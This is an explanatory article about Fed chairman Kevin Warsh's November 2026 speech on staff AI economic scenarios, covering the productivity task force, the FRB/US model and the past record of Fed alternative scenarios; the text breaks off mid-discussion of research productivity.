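# Kevin Warsh and the Federal Reserve's scenarios for artificial intelligence

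## What Warsh announced and who is doing the work

On 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), told a conference in San Francisco that Fed staff economists had begun using models to explore how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the US economy. Stan (2026) reported in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* that Warsh described three outcomes: a boom whose gains workers and investors share, a boom that costs many workers their jobs, and a slowdown after AI disappoints the people who paid for it. Warsh also warned that AI gives power to "bad actors", and said the Fed was thinking about critical infrastructure, the systems the rest of the economy depends on, such as power grids and payment networks.

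Warsh said nothing that day about where interest rates should go, although they are the main reason a central bank studies AI.

### How the Fed sets interest rates, and where AI comes in

The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, one of them in San Francisco. The Board has seven governors, including the chairman, and employs hundreds of economists and analysts, known as the Board staff. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. The seven governors and five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents vote on it, and the chairman has one vote like everyone else.

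Congress has given the Fed a dual mandate for monetary policy of maximum employment and stable prices. The Fed takes stable prices to mean inflation of 2 percent a year. Inflation had been well above that for more than five years when Warsh took over as chairman, as he acknowledged in June (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026).

The FOMC's main tool is the federal funds rate, or policy rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. *Kevin Warsh Does Not Understand the Federal Reserve* (Decker, 2026) is hostile to Warsh but explains clearly how the Fed steers this rate. The Fed pays interest on banks' deposits with it, and no bank will lend to another for less than that. When the Fed pays more, loans throughout the economy become more expensive, and people save more and spend less. Decker adds that a one-day rise would do almost nothing, because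 borrowers and lenders care about the path of the rate over the coming years. Setting the rate well therefore requires a view of where the economy is heading.

AI matters to that view because it could raise labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Suppose that hours worked grow by 0.5 percent a year and output per hour by 1.5 percent. The economy can then produce about 2 percent more each year, and if people try to buy 3 percent more, prices will tend to rise faster. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 percent, production can grow by about 3 percent, and the same growth in demand need not add to inflation. Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe it directly, so when the FOMC sees fast growth, it has to judge whether potential output has grown too. If the FOMC wrongly concludes that it has and keeps rates low, inflation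 rises. If it wrongly concludes that it hasn't and raises rates, people lose work unnecessarily.

Warsh discussed the uncertainty about AI at a news conference on 28 October, after the FOMC had left rates unchanged. According to Reuters' *Warsh to attend Fed jobs and productivity task force hearing* (2026), he asked whether a "productivity miracle" was coming or the change would be slow, and whether AI would make stable prices harder or easier to achieve over the next several years. The San Francisco conference was to take up those questions in public.

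### The speech of 16 November

Throughout the speech, Warsh used the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it as the name for AI in general, and the Fed complied (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). The term does not refer to what researchers have long called "superintelligence", a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human being. In July the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page listed "artificial intelligence" among the technologies under study. The notice for the November conference, the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), has almost the same sentence but with "super intelligence (SI)" instead.

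In his speech, Warsh compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those that spread into most industries, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. He argued that AI is important because, unlike them, it may speed up or even automate the search for new ideas, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026). If that happens, Warsh said, growth could stay well above its long-run average. He did not say that it had happened. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes him as saying that US productivity growth, which has been fairly strong in recent quarters, "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

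The staff's three scenarios, as Warsh described them, run as follows.

- **Shared gains.** AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital both benefit, real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) grows persistently faster than its long-run average, and the country stays near full employment, the lowest unemployment rate that can last without pushing inflation up.
- **Displacement.** Growth is again above average, but AI replaces some jobs instead of helping the people who do them, and because those people cannot move quickly into other work, unemployment rises beyond the full-employment level.
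- **Disappointment.** After heavy investment and large stock market gains, investors lower their expectations, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises, and the recovery that follows comes without the gain in productivity.

Growth is above average both when the gains are shared and when workers lose out, so the FOMC could not tell the two apart from growth figures alone. In an August speech at Jackson Hole, the yearly gathering of central bankers in Wyoming, Warsh had already asked how much of the early surplus would go to owners of scarce assets such as AI labs and chipmakers, and what that would mean for workers (Federal Reserve, 2026).

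Warsh described the three outcomes in his San Francisco speech as "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) also quotes him as saying that one could draw many other outcomes, "probably including one that will prove most accurate". Taken literally, this means the economy will probably follow a path that is not among the three. It would therefore be a mistake to divide 100 percent of the probability among them, or to read the displacement scenario as the Fed's best guess because it sits in the middle.

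The staff scenarios are not presented as more likely than any alternative, unlike the FOMC members' own projections. In June, according to the Federal Reserve transcript, Warsh described those projections as modal forecasts: each member gives the single outcome that seems most likely, even if its probability is below 50%. Warsh declined to submit a projection in June, and the refusal to predict in November ("We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise") is consistent with that decision.

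Warsh had previously promoted AI as a technology that would let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which could allow lower interest rates. Rugaber found that Warsh discussed the downsides more in this speech than in earlier ones, although Warsh did not mention inflation. Saphir and Schneider (2026), in *Fed’s Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*, date the shift in tone to Warsh's arrival at the Fed in May and connect it with the uncertain timing of the productivity gains and the cost of the investment needed to get them. Warsh described the Fed's own role as "neither advocacy nor opposition".

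### Is an attack on infrastructure a fourth scenario?

Some coverage made an attack on critical infrastructure look like a fourth scenario. The headline over Pringle's article, for example, describes the staff as preparing for outcomes "from a growth boom to bad actors attacking critical infrastructure".

Warsh's words give little support for that. His remark about infrastructure follows from a general point about the duties of policymakers, that great opportunities seldom come without risk and that the risks of AI could be harmful if policymakers overlook them. He went on, "SI empowers all, including bad actors", and said that "we" were therefore thinking especially of critical infrastructure. In that passage "we" refers to policymakers, and Warsh does not mention the staff or their models.

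A scenario also needs a path for the economy, and each of the three has at least a direction for growth and unemployment. None of the press accounts of the speech describes how an attack would affect output or jobs, or how the economy would recover. Stan counts three scenarios and quotes the warning separately, while the EconoTimes summary of the scenarios omits the warning. Warsh therefore seems to have named a risk that worries the Fed without saying that anyone had modeled it. The staff may still model it, since Warsh allowed for many other outcomes. The Fed also has reasons beyond interest rates to worry about infrastructure, because it supervises banks and runs payment systems that they use to settle what they owe each other.

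Pringle's comparison with Wall Street is also somewhat overstated. Pringle likens the staff's work to the war room JPMorgan set up in January 2025 to analyze the incoming president's policies, and notes that Warsh once worked at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Banks do this kind of planning to decide how they and their clients should act. Warsh said the staff were evaluating contingencies, but his speech, as reported, contained no plan for what the Fed would do if one of them occurred.

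### The task force on productivity and jobs

The speech opened a conference for a project separate from the scenarios. On 17 June 2026, after his first FOMC meeting as chairman, Warsh announced five task forces to review how the Fed conducts monetary policy. Each was to start from first principles, examine current practice and propose next steps for policymakers to consider. On 9 July the Federal Reserve (2026) named three outside leaders for each task force.

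| Task force | Subject | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | How the Fed explains its deliberations and decisions | Peter Fisher (University of Washington); Arminio Fraga (Gávea Investimentos, former head of Brazil's central bank); Mervyn King (former governor of the Bank of England) |
| Balance sheet policy | Costs and benefits of the way the Fed now manages its assets and liabilities | Karen Dynan (Harvard); Raghuram Rajan (Chicago, former governor of the Reserve Bank of India); Jeremy Stein (Harvard, former Fed governor) |
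| Data | Quality and speed of the economic data behind the Fed's decisions | Raj Chetty (Harvard); Doug McMillon (former chief executive of Walmart); Kevin Murphy (Chicago) |
| Productivity and jobs | Economic impact of new general-purpose technologies, including AI | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz); Charles "Chad" Jones (Stanford, on leave at Anthropic); Asha Sharma (Microsoft) |
| Inflation frameworks | How the Fed understands and responds to the causes of inflation | Greg Mankiw (Harvard); Thomas Sargent (New York University); William White (C.D. Howe Institute, formerly of the Bank for International Settlements) |

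Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, including AI companies. Jones is an economist known for work on how new ideas drive long-run growth, the mechanism Warsh stressed in the speech. He is spending a leave at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Sharma runs Microsoft's Xbox business.

In June Warsh hoped that most or all of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. Brown (2026) reported in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* that he conceded in October that some might miss that date. The productivity and jobs group had not yet issued its report when it met in San Francisco, and the conference notice set no date for the findings. However, Andreessen previewed a contribution to the report in the closing session.

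The Fed says that the task forces work independently, with support from its staff, and deliver their findings to the FOMC. The task force's findings will be the judgment of three outsiders, Andreessen, Jones and Sharma, on how policymakers should think about technology. The scenarios are the work of Board employees, whose job is to supply the governors and the FOMC with analysis. Some of the confusion between the two arises because staff help the outsiders and Warsh chose to reveal the staff's modeling at the outsiders' conference. But he credited the scenarios to the Board's staff alone, and the press accounts of the speech do not mention any part the three outsiders played in them.

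### Who chose the advisers, and who decides

Saphir and Schneider observe that every member of the productivity and jobs task force comes from the technology world. By contrast, most of the other groups' leaders are academic economists or former central bankers, as the table shows. Even the data group, which includes a retail executive, has two academics. Jones, a Stanford professor, is a partial exception, but all three leaders of the productivity and jobs group currently work for firms that stand to gain if businesses and governments expect a great deal from AI.

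Jones, the only academic economist in the group that hosted the San Francisco conference, attended but did not speak. According to Brown, Andreessen told the audience that the reason was Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, which Saphir and Schneider say would value the company at more than $1 trillion. The conference was the only public event that any of the five task forces had scheduled.

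The July announcement gives the leaders' employers but contains no rules about what investments they must disclose or when they must step aside. Warsh, as a public official, faced firmer requirements and sold his holdings in AI firms under the Fed's ethics rules. He had promised to dispose of roughly $150 million in holdings, and in a letter of 15 May on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked who had bought the assets and on what terms. The letter concerns only Warsh's finances, as the task force did not yet exist.

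Saphir and Schneider write that neither the technology group's members nor Warsh will have the last word on what becomes Fed policy. In June, Warsh said of the communications task force that policymakers would listen hard to the experts and "make our own decision". Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed and one of the officials who will weigh the recommendations, told Saphir and Schneider he hoped to hear "the strongest possible evangelist's view, as well as the strongest possible other view".

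That reply addresses the fear that three people from the industry will set policy, but it is weaker against the fear that they will choose the questions and the evidence. Warsh said in June that a good task force needs a range of people, "both by backgrounds and predispositions", who can argue with one another. That is a fair standard, and this task force does poorly on backgrounds. The conference partly made up for this with a panel that included the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and Cecilia Rouse, president of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

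Predispositions are harder to judge. Andreessen told the conference that both utopians and doomers would be disappointed, because regulation and other barriers would keep AI out of large parts of the economy. This is an argument for lighter regulation, which would suit him as an investor in technology companies, even though it doesn't promote AI. If an interest does influence the final report, it may affect how the report explains a small boom more than how large a boom it predicts.

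### What the Board has published about the scenarios

The Board has posted the prepared text of the speech, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (Warsh, 2026), and the San Francisco Fed streamed the event live. The Fed also publishes data on AI, and Pringle mentions figures on adoption by firm size and on AI investment's contribution to the economy. Those figures cover what has already happened, so they cannot replace the scenarios.

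The public has only Warsh's verbal sketch of the scenarios, and the press accounts of it contain no numbers. Growth is "above its long-run average" in two of the scenarios, but Warsh did not say by how much or for how many years. He came closest to giving a magnitude when he said the rise in unemployment after a disappointment would be "more notable", apparently than the rise in the displacement scenario. The accounts also don't name the models or give any probabilities. By contrast, the median projections that FOMC members released in June put real GDP growth at 2.2 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027, with unemployment at about 4.3 percent. An outsider can check figures like those against events a year later and see how far off they were, which isn't possible when growth is described only as above average.

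The most important missing detail for monetary policy is what the staff assumed about the interest rate. Any model of the whole economy has to assume something about how the FOMC behaves. If the staff assumed that the FOMC cuts the policy rate quickly when share prices fall, unemployment in the disappointment scenario will be lower than if they assumed that it waits. Without knowing that assumption, a reader cannot tell how much of the damage in a scenario comes from AI and how much from the Fed's response.

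## How Fed staff build scenarios and how past ones fared

The Board staff have given the FOMC alternative scenarios since 1968. To build one, they start from the baseline, their central projection for the economy, and pick a disturbance, such as faster productivity growth. They enter the disturbance into a computer model together with a rule for how the FOMC sets the policy rate. The model produces new paths for growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate over the next few years. The difference between those paths and the baseline is the estimated effect of the disturbance.

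Fed staff put most of their work into the baseline. In *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026), who work at the Board, describe the baseline as the judgment of a large team that draws on several models. They write that an alternative scenario usually comes from a single model, with some adjustment by hand and a short explanation. In the first two decades of this century, the staff's briefing book for an FOMC meeting typically had six or seven alternative scenarios.

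The assumed interest-rate rule can change a scenario's result a great deal. For the September 2018 FOMC meeting, the staff modeled the same increase in trade barriers twice. GDP grew by 2.5 percent in 2019 in the baseline, shrank by 0.3 percent in one version, and grew by 0.4 percent in the other, which the staff labeled "see through". Central bankers "see through" a tariff when they don't raise rates in response to the higher prices it causes, so the 0.7-point difference between the two versions seems to come from the assumed policy.

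### The FRB/US model

For most scenarios since the late 1990s, the staff have used FRB/US, a large set of equations for the US economy that the Board adopted in 1996. *The FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) describes how the parts fit together. In the model, some households spend their whole income every quarter, while others base their spending on the income they expect over a lifetime and adjust it gradually. Firms invest more when they expect higher sales or when capital becomes cheaper. Long-term interest rates depend on where investors expect the policy rate to go, and share prices depend on company earnings. Inflation depends on expected inflation, on how much of the economy's capacity is idle, and on the prices of food, energy and imports.

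In FRB/US, potential output grows with labor supply, the capital stock and multifactor productivity, which is the output firms get from a given amount of labor, capital and energy together. The model has no equation for AI, so to simulate an AI boom, someone has to enter assumptions about how much faster multifactor productivity will grow and for how long.

The user also has to decide how people in the model look ahead. They can understand the whole model and foresee what a disturbance will do, or they can extrapolate from the way a few measures, such as inflation and the policy rate, have usually moved together. When the policy rate unexpectedly rises by 1 percentage point, the output gap (actual output minus potential, as a percentage of potential) falls by up to 0.4 points if people extrapolate, but by only 0.1 if they have full foresight. The user can also mix the two, for instance by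 giving investors foresight but not households.

*Macro Modeling at the FRB*, a set of slides by Herbst (2018), called FRB/US the main macroeconomic model in use at the Board, but the AI scenarios may come from a different one. Warsh said only that the staff were applying "stylized, model-based frameworks", according to Pringle. A stylized model leaves out most of the economy's detail to isolate one mechanism. His phrase could describe FRB/US with a simple, hand-picked disturbance, or one of the smaller models that the staff used more and more in the 2010s, whose structure is based more on economic theory and less on past data. Or the staff may have built a new model for the purpose, as they did in December 2020, when they joined a small economic model to a model of how a virus spreads so that consumption and production would respond to the pandemic.

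Economists have good reason to go beyond FRB/US for the displacement scenario because the model combines labor and capital using a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. In its usual textbook form, with competitive markets, workers as a group receive a constant share of income however fast technology improves. An economist who wants to show AI moving income from workers to the owners of capital would have to override that formula or use another.

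### A worked example

Suppose that potential output grows by 2 percent a year in the baseline, with 1.5 points of that coming from labor productivity. In the scenario, AI raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent for three years, after which it returns to 1.5 percent. At the end of the three years the level of productivity, relative to the baseline, is

1.025³ ÷ 1.015³ ≈ 1.03,

or about 3 percent higher. It stays 3 percent higher afterward, even though growth is back to normal.

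The effect on inflation depends partly on how quickly people spend the gain. The table starts with output and potential output both at 100 and compares two cases. In the cautious case, households and firms are slow to notice that they are getting richer, and total spending grows by 2.5 percent a year. In the eager case, they expect the gain and spend ahead of it, so spending grows by 3.5 percent a year.

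| Year | Baseline output | Potential output with the gain | Cautious spending (output gap) | Eager spending (output gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 102.5 (−0.5%) | 103.5 (+0.5%) |
| 2 | 104.0 | 106.1 | 105.1 (−1.0%) | 107.1 (+1.0%) |
| 3 | 106.1 | 109.3 | 107.7 (−1.4%) | 110.9 (+1.5%) |

The productivity gain is the same in both cases. Cautious spending leaves the economy with idle capacity, which pushes inflation down, while eager spending raises demand above what the economy can comfortably produce, which pushes inflation up. The spending figures are made up for the example. A full model has to calculate them, and they would change as the FOMC moved the policy rate.

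A second effect is that higher productivity makes each unit cheaper to produce, which lowers inflation whatever happens to spending. Laforte and Roberts (2014), in *November 2014 update of the FRB/US model*, ran experiments that include both effects. In the first, they raised multifactor productivity immediately and permanently by 1 percent. Spending hardly moved at the start, so output fell short of potential, inflation dropped and the policy rate came down. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider report that, in the same experiment with a slightly earlier version of the model, the output gap falls by 0.8 points, inflation by 0.2 and the policy rate by as much as 0.4, and the gap closes after three to four years.

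Laforte and Roberts then raised productivity growth by 1 percentage point and let the increase fade gradually. This time households and firms expected higher incomes and spent more before the extra output arrived. Lower costs still reduced inflation. But the rule for the policy rate also responds to the output gap, which was now positive, and on balance the rate rose. Faster productivity growth can therefore call for higher interest rates even while it lowers inflation.

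New York Fed president Williams (2026) reached a related result in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, using a different model, his bank's own. If everyone recognizes faster productivity growth at once, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a point and inflation-adjusted interest rates rise immediately. If people catch on slowly, inflation falls by more and for longer, and interest rates rise later. The models differ on investment, though. In the New York Fed's model, immediate recognition causes investment to drop sharply, which Williams describes as at odds with experience. In FRB/US, the prospect of higher incomes makes firms and households spend more.

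History suggests that people are slow to recognize changes in the trend of productivity growth. Growth over a single year has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent, so a change in the trend is hard to see. Productivity slowed in the early 1970s, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers did not sharply cut its estimate of the trend until 1979. Professional forecasters also took several years to recognize the acceleration of the mid-1990s.

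Still, the Federal Reserve said in a February 2000 report that by May 1999 spending had appeared to be growing faster than the economy's potential, even allowing for the rise in productivity. Anderson and Kliesen, economists at the St. Louis Fed, concluded that policymakers at first welcomed the productivity gains of the 1990s but later saw them as a threat, mainly because the gains stimulated demand.

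AI scenarios may be most realistic if they assume that investors foresee productivity gains while households extrapolate from past data. Investors have already paid for gains that had not clearly appeared in the productivity figures when Warsh spoke.

### Half a century of alternative scenarios

The phrase "alternative scenarios" first appears in the FOMC's public records in April 1968. An arrangement among central banks to hold down the price of gold had just collapsed, and Robert Solomon, who ran the Board's international finance division, described two possible outcomes to the committee. In one, confidence in the existing gold price returned. In the other, the instability came back because the United States failed to correct its balance of payments.

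Herbst and colleagues found 1,265 staff scenarios in the records from then until 2020. They left out any that differed from the baseline only in FOMC policy. For 1,132 of them, all from 1989 or later, they also collected the staff's explanations and the available forecasts. They then sorted the scenarios by type of disturbance, using a large language model for a first pass and correcting its work themselves.

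| Category | What changes | Titles the staff used |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate demand | Spending by households and firms | Housing Slump; Stronger Investment |
| Aggregate supply | What the economy is able to produce | Faster Productivity Growth; Greater Supply-Side Damage |
| External and global risks | Conditions abroad, oil prices, the dollar | Higher Oil Prices; Stronger Dollar |
| Financial markets and stability | Share prices, credit, the health of the financial system | Stock Market Correction; Higher Bond Premiums |
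| Fiscal and regulatory | Government policy other than the Fed's | Fiscal Cliff; Political Gridlock |
| Public expectations | What people believe about the future, above all about inflation | Unanchored Inflation Expectations; Brighter Expectations |

Growth and inflation generally moved in the same direction in the demand scenarios and in opposite directions in the supply scenarios, as textbook economics predicts. This matters for the FOMC because a demand slump gives it reason only to cut rates, while a supply problem gives it reasons both to cut and to raise them.

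The scenarios also became more elaborate. In November 1999 the staff modeled a 20 percent fall in share prices only by making households poorer, so that they spent less. A similar scenario in June 2018 included tighter credit, worse sentiment, and a policy rate that fell as low as it could go. In 1995 the staff had assumed that policymakers would know at once if the lowest sustainable unemployment rate changed. By 2016 policymakers in the model found out only gradually and made persistent mistakes in the meantime. An AI scenario needs to include the same gradual learning and mistakes, since the FOMC can't observe potential output.

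Herbst and colleagues give examples of productivity scenarios from 1999, 2003, 2015 and 2018. They count these under aggregate supply rather than separately, so it is unclear how many of the 1,265 scenarios concerned productivity. None of the scenario titles they print mentions a technology.

The table for November 1999, near the peak of the internet boom, resembles what Warsh described 27 years later. The baseline had GDP growing by 3.5 percent in both 2000 and 2001. In a scenario with faster productivity growth, GDP grew by 4.2 percent in 2000 and 5.6 percent in 2001. In another, where share prices fell by 20 percent, it grew by 2.4 percent in each year. A recession began in March 2001, and growth that year was lower than in any of the six alternatives to the baseline.

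### How the scenarios compared with events

For each FOMC meeting, Herbst and colleagues found which path, the baseline or one of the scenarios, came closest to what the economy did over the following year. They squared the errors for GDP growth and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), weighted the two equally and took the square root, so a perfect match scores zero. The table gives the meeting with the smallest error in each year.

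| Meeting | Closest path | Error |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | 11,000 Wilshire (a fall in a broad index of share prices) | 0.70 |
| November 2001 | Stronger Sentiment, Policy Tightening | 0.10 |
| September 2002 | Baseline | 0.12 |
| January 2003 | Faster Productivity Growth | 0.51 |
| August 2004 | Less-Favorable Supply Conditions | 0.05 |
| November 2005 | Stagflation with Monetary Policy Response | 0.10 |
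| June 2006 | Housing Slump | 0.08 |
| March 2007 | Business Pessimism | 0.04 |
| December 2008 | Bigger Fiscal Package | 0.32 |
| September 2009 | Labor Market Damage | 0.26 |
| March 2010 | Persistent Caution | 0.25 |
| December 2011 | Greater Supply-Side Damage | 0.25 |
| October 2012 | Baseline | 0.07 |
| July 2013 | Baseline | 0.04 |
| October 2014 | Lower Long-Term Inflation Expectations | 0.14 |
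| July 2015 | Weaker Labor Productivity, Slower Output Growth | 0.12 |
| April 2016 | Stronger Foreign Growth and Weaker Dollar | 0.09 |
| September 2017 | Baseline | 0.09 |
| March 2018 | Recession | 0.17 |
| October 2019 | Recession | 0.15 |
| April 2020 | Early Moderation | 0.94 |

Across all the meetings, the baseline came closest 16 percent of the time, slightly more than the 14 percent expected from picking one of seven paths at random. Financial scenarios consistently beat the baseline from 2006 to 2009, and scenarios about global risks did best early in the pandemic. In the calm years from 2012 to 2017, the baseline often came closest. At some meetings during the financial crisis and the pandemic, even the best path had an error above 2.5.

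Herbst and colleagues conclude that the staff's scenarios covered a broad and plausible range of risks, and that the scenarios closest to what happened often matched the direction of the change but not its size. Examples include the housing slump and the labor market damage after the crisis.

The baseline's result is less bad than it looks, because the baseline can be the best single guide on average even if, in most individual cases, a scenario on the right side of it is closer to the outcome. Similarly, if seven people guess the weight of an ox and one of them always picks the middle of the range, that person will seldom be the closest but will rarely be far off.

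The scenarios that came closest also deserve some suspicion, because a scenario can match the numbers while its story is wrong. "Recession" came closest of the March 2018 scenarios, but no recession began until February 2020. A likely explanation comes from the staff's September 2018 "Recession" scenario, in which growth was the same as in the baseline through 2020 and the downturn came only in 2021. If the March version had a similar shape, it did well because its recession hadn't started yet. The October 2019 version did well for a year that included the pandemic, which nobody at the Fed could have had in mind. Herbst and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and warn against treating it as a statistical race.

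### "Wall Street-style"?

Pringle's label is based on JPMorgan's war room and on similar teams that Bank of America and Citigroup reportedly set up to support investors. Both the banks and the Fed prepare for several outcomes at once. But the banks were reacting to one president's policies, while the Board staff trace the effects of many kinds of disturbance on the whole economy over several years.

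The Fed's stress tests of banks more closely resemble Warsh's AI scenarios. The Fed specifies a severe hypothetical recession, with paths for measures such as unemployment, house prices and share prices, and estimates how much large banks would lose and whether they would have enough capital left. Herbst's slides list stress tests and alternative scenarios among the uses of FRB/US. But stress tests are deliberately harsh, and their results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Two of Warsh's three AI scenarios have above-average growth, and he did not announce any consequences that would follow from the exercise.

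The alternative scenarios in the staff's briefing books are by far the closest match. Such scenarios were routine when Warsh was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, so he could have got the idea from them rather than from Wall Street. In January 2025 his predecessor, Jerome Powell, called them "one of the best things" the staff does.

Scenarios about AI aren't new at the Fed either. AI Coachella Valley's *The Fed Maps Three AI Futures* (2026) reports that Governor Michael Barr described three AI scenarios for the labor market in February, including a "jobless boom". A 2025 speech by a Fed official, reposted by Compliance Alliance, refers to two earlier scenarios. Officials presented those scenarios in speeches, whereas Warsh said that the Board's staff were now using models to generate them.

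The timing of the disclosure is more unusual. Warsh described the AI scenarios when the staff had only begun work on them. The staff scenarios Powell mentioned in December 2024, when a reporter asked about tariffs, were already years old. The Fed releases the FOMC's briefing books after about five years, which is why the study by Herbst and colleagues, published in 2026, stops at 2020. If the AI scenarios went to the FOMC in 2026, the Fed would release their numbers around the start of 2032 on its usual schedule.

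### Limits of the method

FRB/US reflects the period its data come from. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider acknowledge that inflation responds only weakly to the policy rate in their 2014 version, because they estimated that part of the model on decades of low and stable inflation. If AI changes how firms hire or set prices, equations that fit the past may mislead, though the staff can change them, as they did for the pandemic. An official who ignores the model also relies on the past, but with assumptions that nobody else can inspect. Alan Blinder, then a Fed governor, defended an earlier and much-criticized model in 1994 by saying that "nobody has to believe these numbers" but that he knew of no other way to get any.

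The economic assumptions deserve more attention than the technical ones about AI. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary from August 2026, cites work by Karger and colleagues on why forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 differ. Disagreement about AI's future capabilities explained a tiny fraction of the variation, while disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI explained roughly 16 percent, about fifty times as much. Better information from AI companies would therefore leave most of the staff's uncertainty unresolved.

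Three or even seven scenarios are also very few. FRB/US can produce a wider range. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider ran it 1,000 times with random disturbances drawn from its past errors. Their baseline for unemployment three years ahead was 5.4 percent, and 70 percent of the runs fell between 3.8 and 7.0 percent. But disturbances drawn from the past can't include one that has never happened, and a single worked-out story can explain how the economy reached an outcome, which a band on a chart doesn't. In January 2002 two Board economists, David Reifschneider and John Williams, gave the FOMC "An Illustration of How the Funds Rate Could Hit Zero", which showed paths for the rate (Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2002). The FOMC cut the rate almost to zero nearly seven years later.

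The lack of probabilities is harder to excuse, because the FOMC has to decide how much weight each scenario deserves. Nobody has a sound basis for saying that displacement has, for example, a 23 percent chance, and a made-up figure would give false confidence. But from 2008 to 2020 the staff stated in words, alongside the scenarios, whether uncertainty was higher than usual and whether the risks leaned up or down. The FOMC could not have learned this by counting scenarios, since Herbst and colleagues found that the staff did not include more gloomy ones when they thought the risks to growth were on the downside. The staff could make similar judgments about AI.

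People may also read a scenario as a forecast, particularly when the Fed chairman describes it in public. A disclaimer helps a little, but including varied scenarios probably helps more, because readers can't easily mistake one for the staff's opinion when others show the opposite. Of the 168 briefing books since 2000, 88 percent had scenarios in at least three of the four combinations of higher or lower growth with higher or lower inflation. Warsh's three scenarios differ on growth and unemployment, but he did not say what happens to inflation in any of them.

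## A productivity boom with widely shared gains

In Warsh's most favorable scenario, GDP grows faster than its long-run average for years, the country stays near full employment, and workers and owners of capital both gain. Growth that fades after three years would not qualify.

### Where growth comes from

Economists trace growth to its sources with a method called growth accounting. In its simplest version, for small changes,

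GDP growth ≈ growth in hours + growth in labor productivity.

If hours worked grow by 0.3 percent a year and productivity by 2 percent, GDP grows by about 2.3 percent a year. If AI raises productivity growth to 3 percent, GDP grows by about 3.3 percent. After ten years, GDP is 38 percent larger than at the start instead of 26 percent, or about 10 percent larger than it would have been at the slower rate.

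A further step divides labor productivity growth in two:

labor productivity growth ≈ multifactor productivity growth + α × growth in capital per hour.

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, about one-third in many textbook examples. AI can raise both terms. Buying more servers gives a firm's employees more capital to work with, and using AI to get more done with existing staff and equipment raises multifactor productivity.

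Productivity growth that relies on capital alone is hard to sustain. Adding 1 percentage point that way would require capital per hour to grow 3 points faster every year. Capital would then outgrow output, and the country would have to invest a growing share of its income. Faster multifactor productivity growth avoids this limit. An increase of about 0.7 points would eventually be enough, because the extra output would pay for new capital that supplies the other 0.3. Building data centers can therefore raise productivity for some years, but growth will stay high only if firms keep finding better ways to use them.

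### A higher level or faster growth

Even a long boom can end, and people may not be able to tell for years whether it will. The table continues the example above with two cases. In both, AI raises productivity growth to 3 percent. Growth returns to 2 percent after ten years in the first case and stays at 3 percent in the second.

| Years since the boom began | Gain in GDP if growth slows after ten years | Gain in GDP if faster growth lasts |
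|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 21% |
| 30 | 10% | 34% |

Economists call it a level effect when growth returns to normal but output stays permanently higher, and a growth effect when growth stays higher. The figures for the two cases are identical for the first ten years.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a 2025 Fed staff paper by Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, used three inventions to show how technologies differ in their effect on productivity. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once nearly everyone had one, the benefit remained but the extra growth stopped. The electric dynamo, a machine that generates current, had a longer effect because it kept improving and other inventors built on it. The microscope made research more productive. The paper concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images and code,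 has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

A technology like the dynamo would be enough for Warsh's scenario, since several decades of growth from spin-off inventions would count as persistent even if the inventions eventually ran out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four of the Board's economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judge that AI already looks like such a technology. Its use is spreading widely, it has prompted related inventions such as coding assistants and new chips, and the models are improving fast. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, though they call the size and timing very uncertain.

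The distinction also matters for interest rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, discussed it on 13 November in a speech on productivity, *New technology, old questions* (Jefferson, 2026). He said that if AI makes productivity grow permanently faster, firms may want to invest more and so need more funding, "raising the level of interest rates" (quoted by Rugaber). A level effect would not raise rates permanently, because firms would eventually have made all the investments it justified.

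### Can AI speed up the search for ideas?

Warsh has gone further and suggested that AI resembles the microscope. He said in his Jackson Hole speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), that scaling laws were "changing both the method and speed of innovation". Scaling laws describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. Rugaber reports that in November Warsh said lasting faster growth would depend on whether "idea generation broadens". If AI sped up research only in software and mathematics, most of the economy's research would remain as slow as before.

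One of Warsh's own advisers has done much of the work that shows how demanding this is. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Chad Jones, Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb started from a simple identity:

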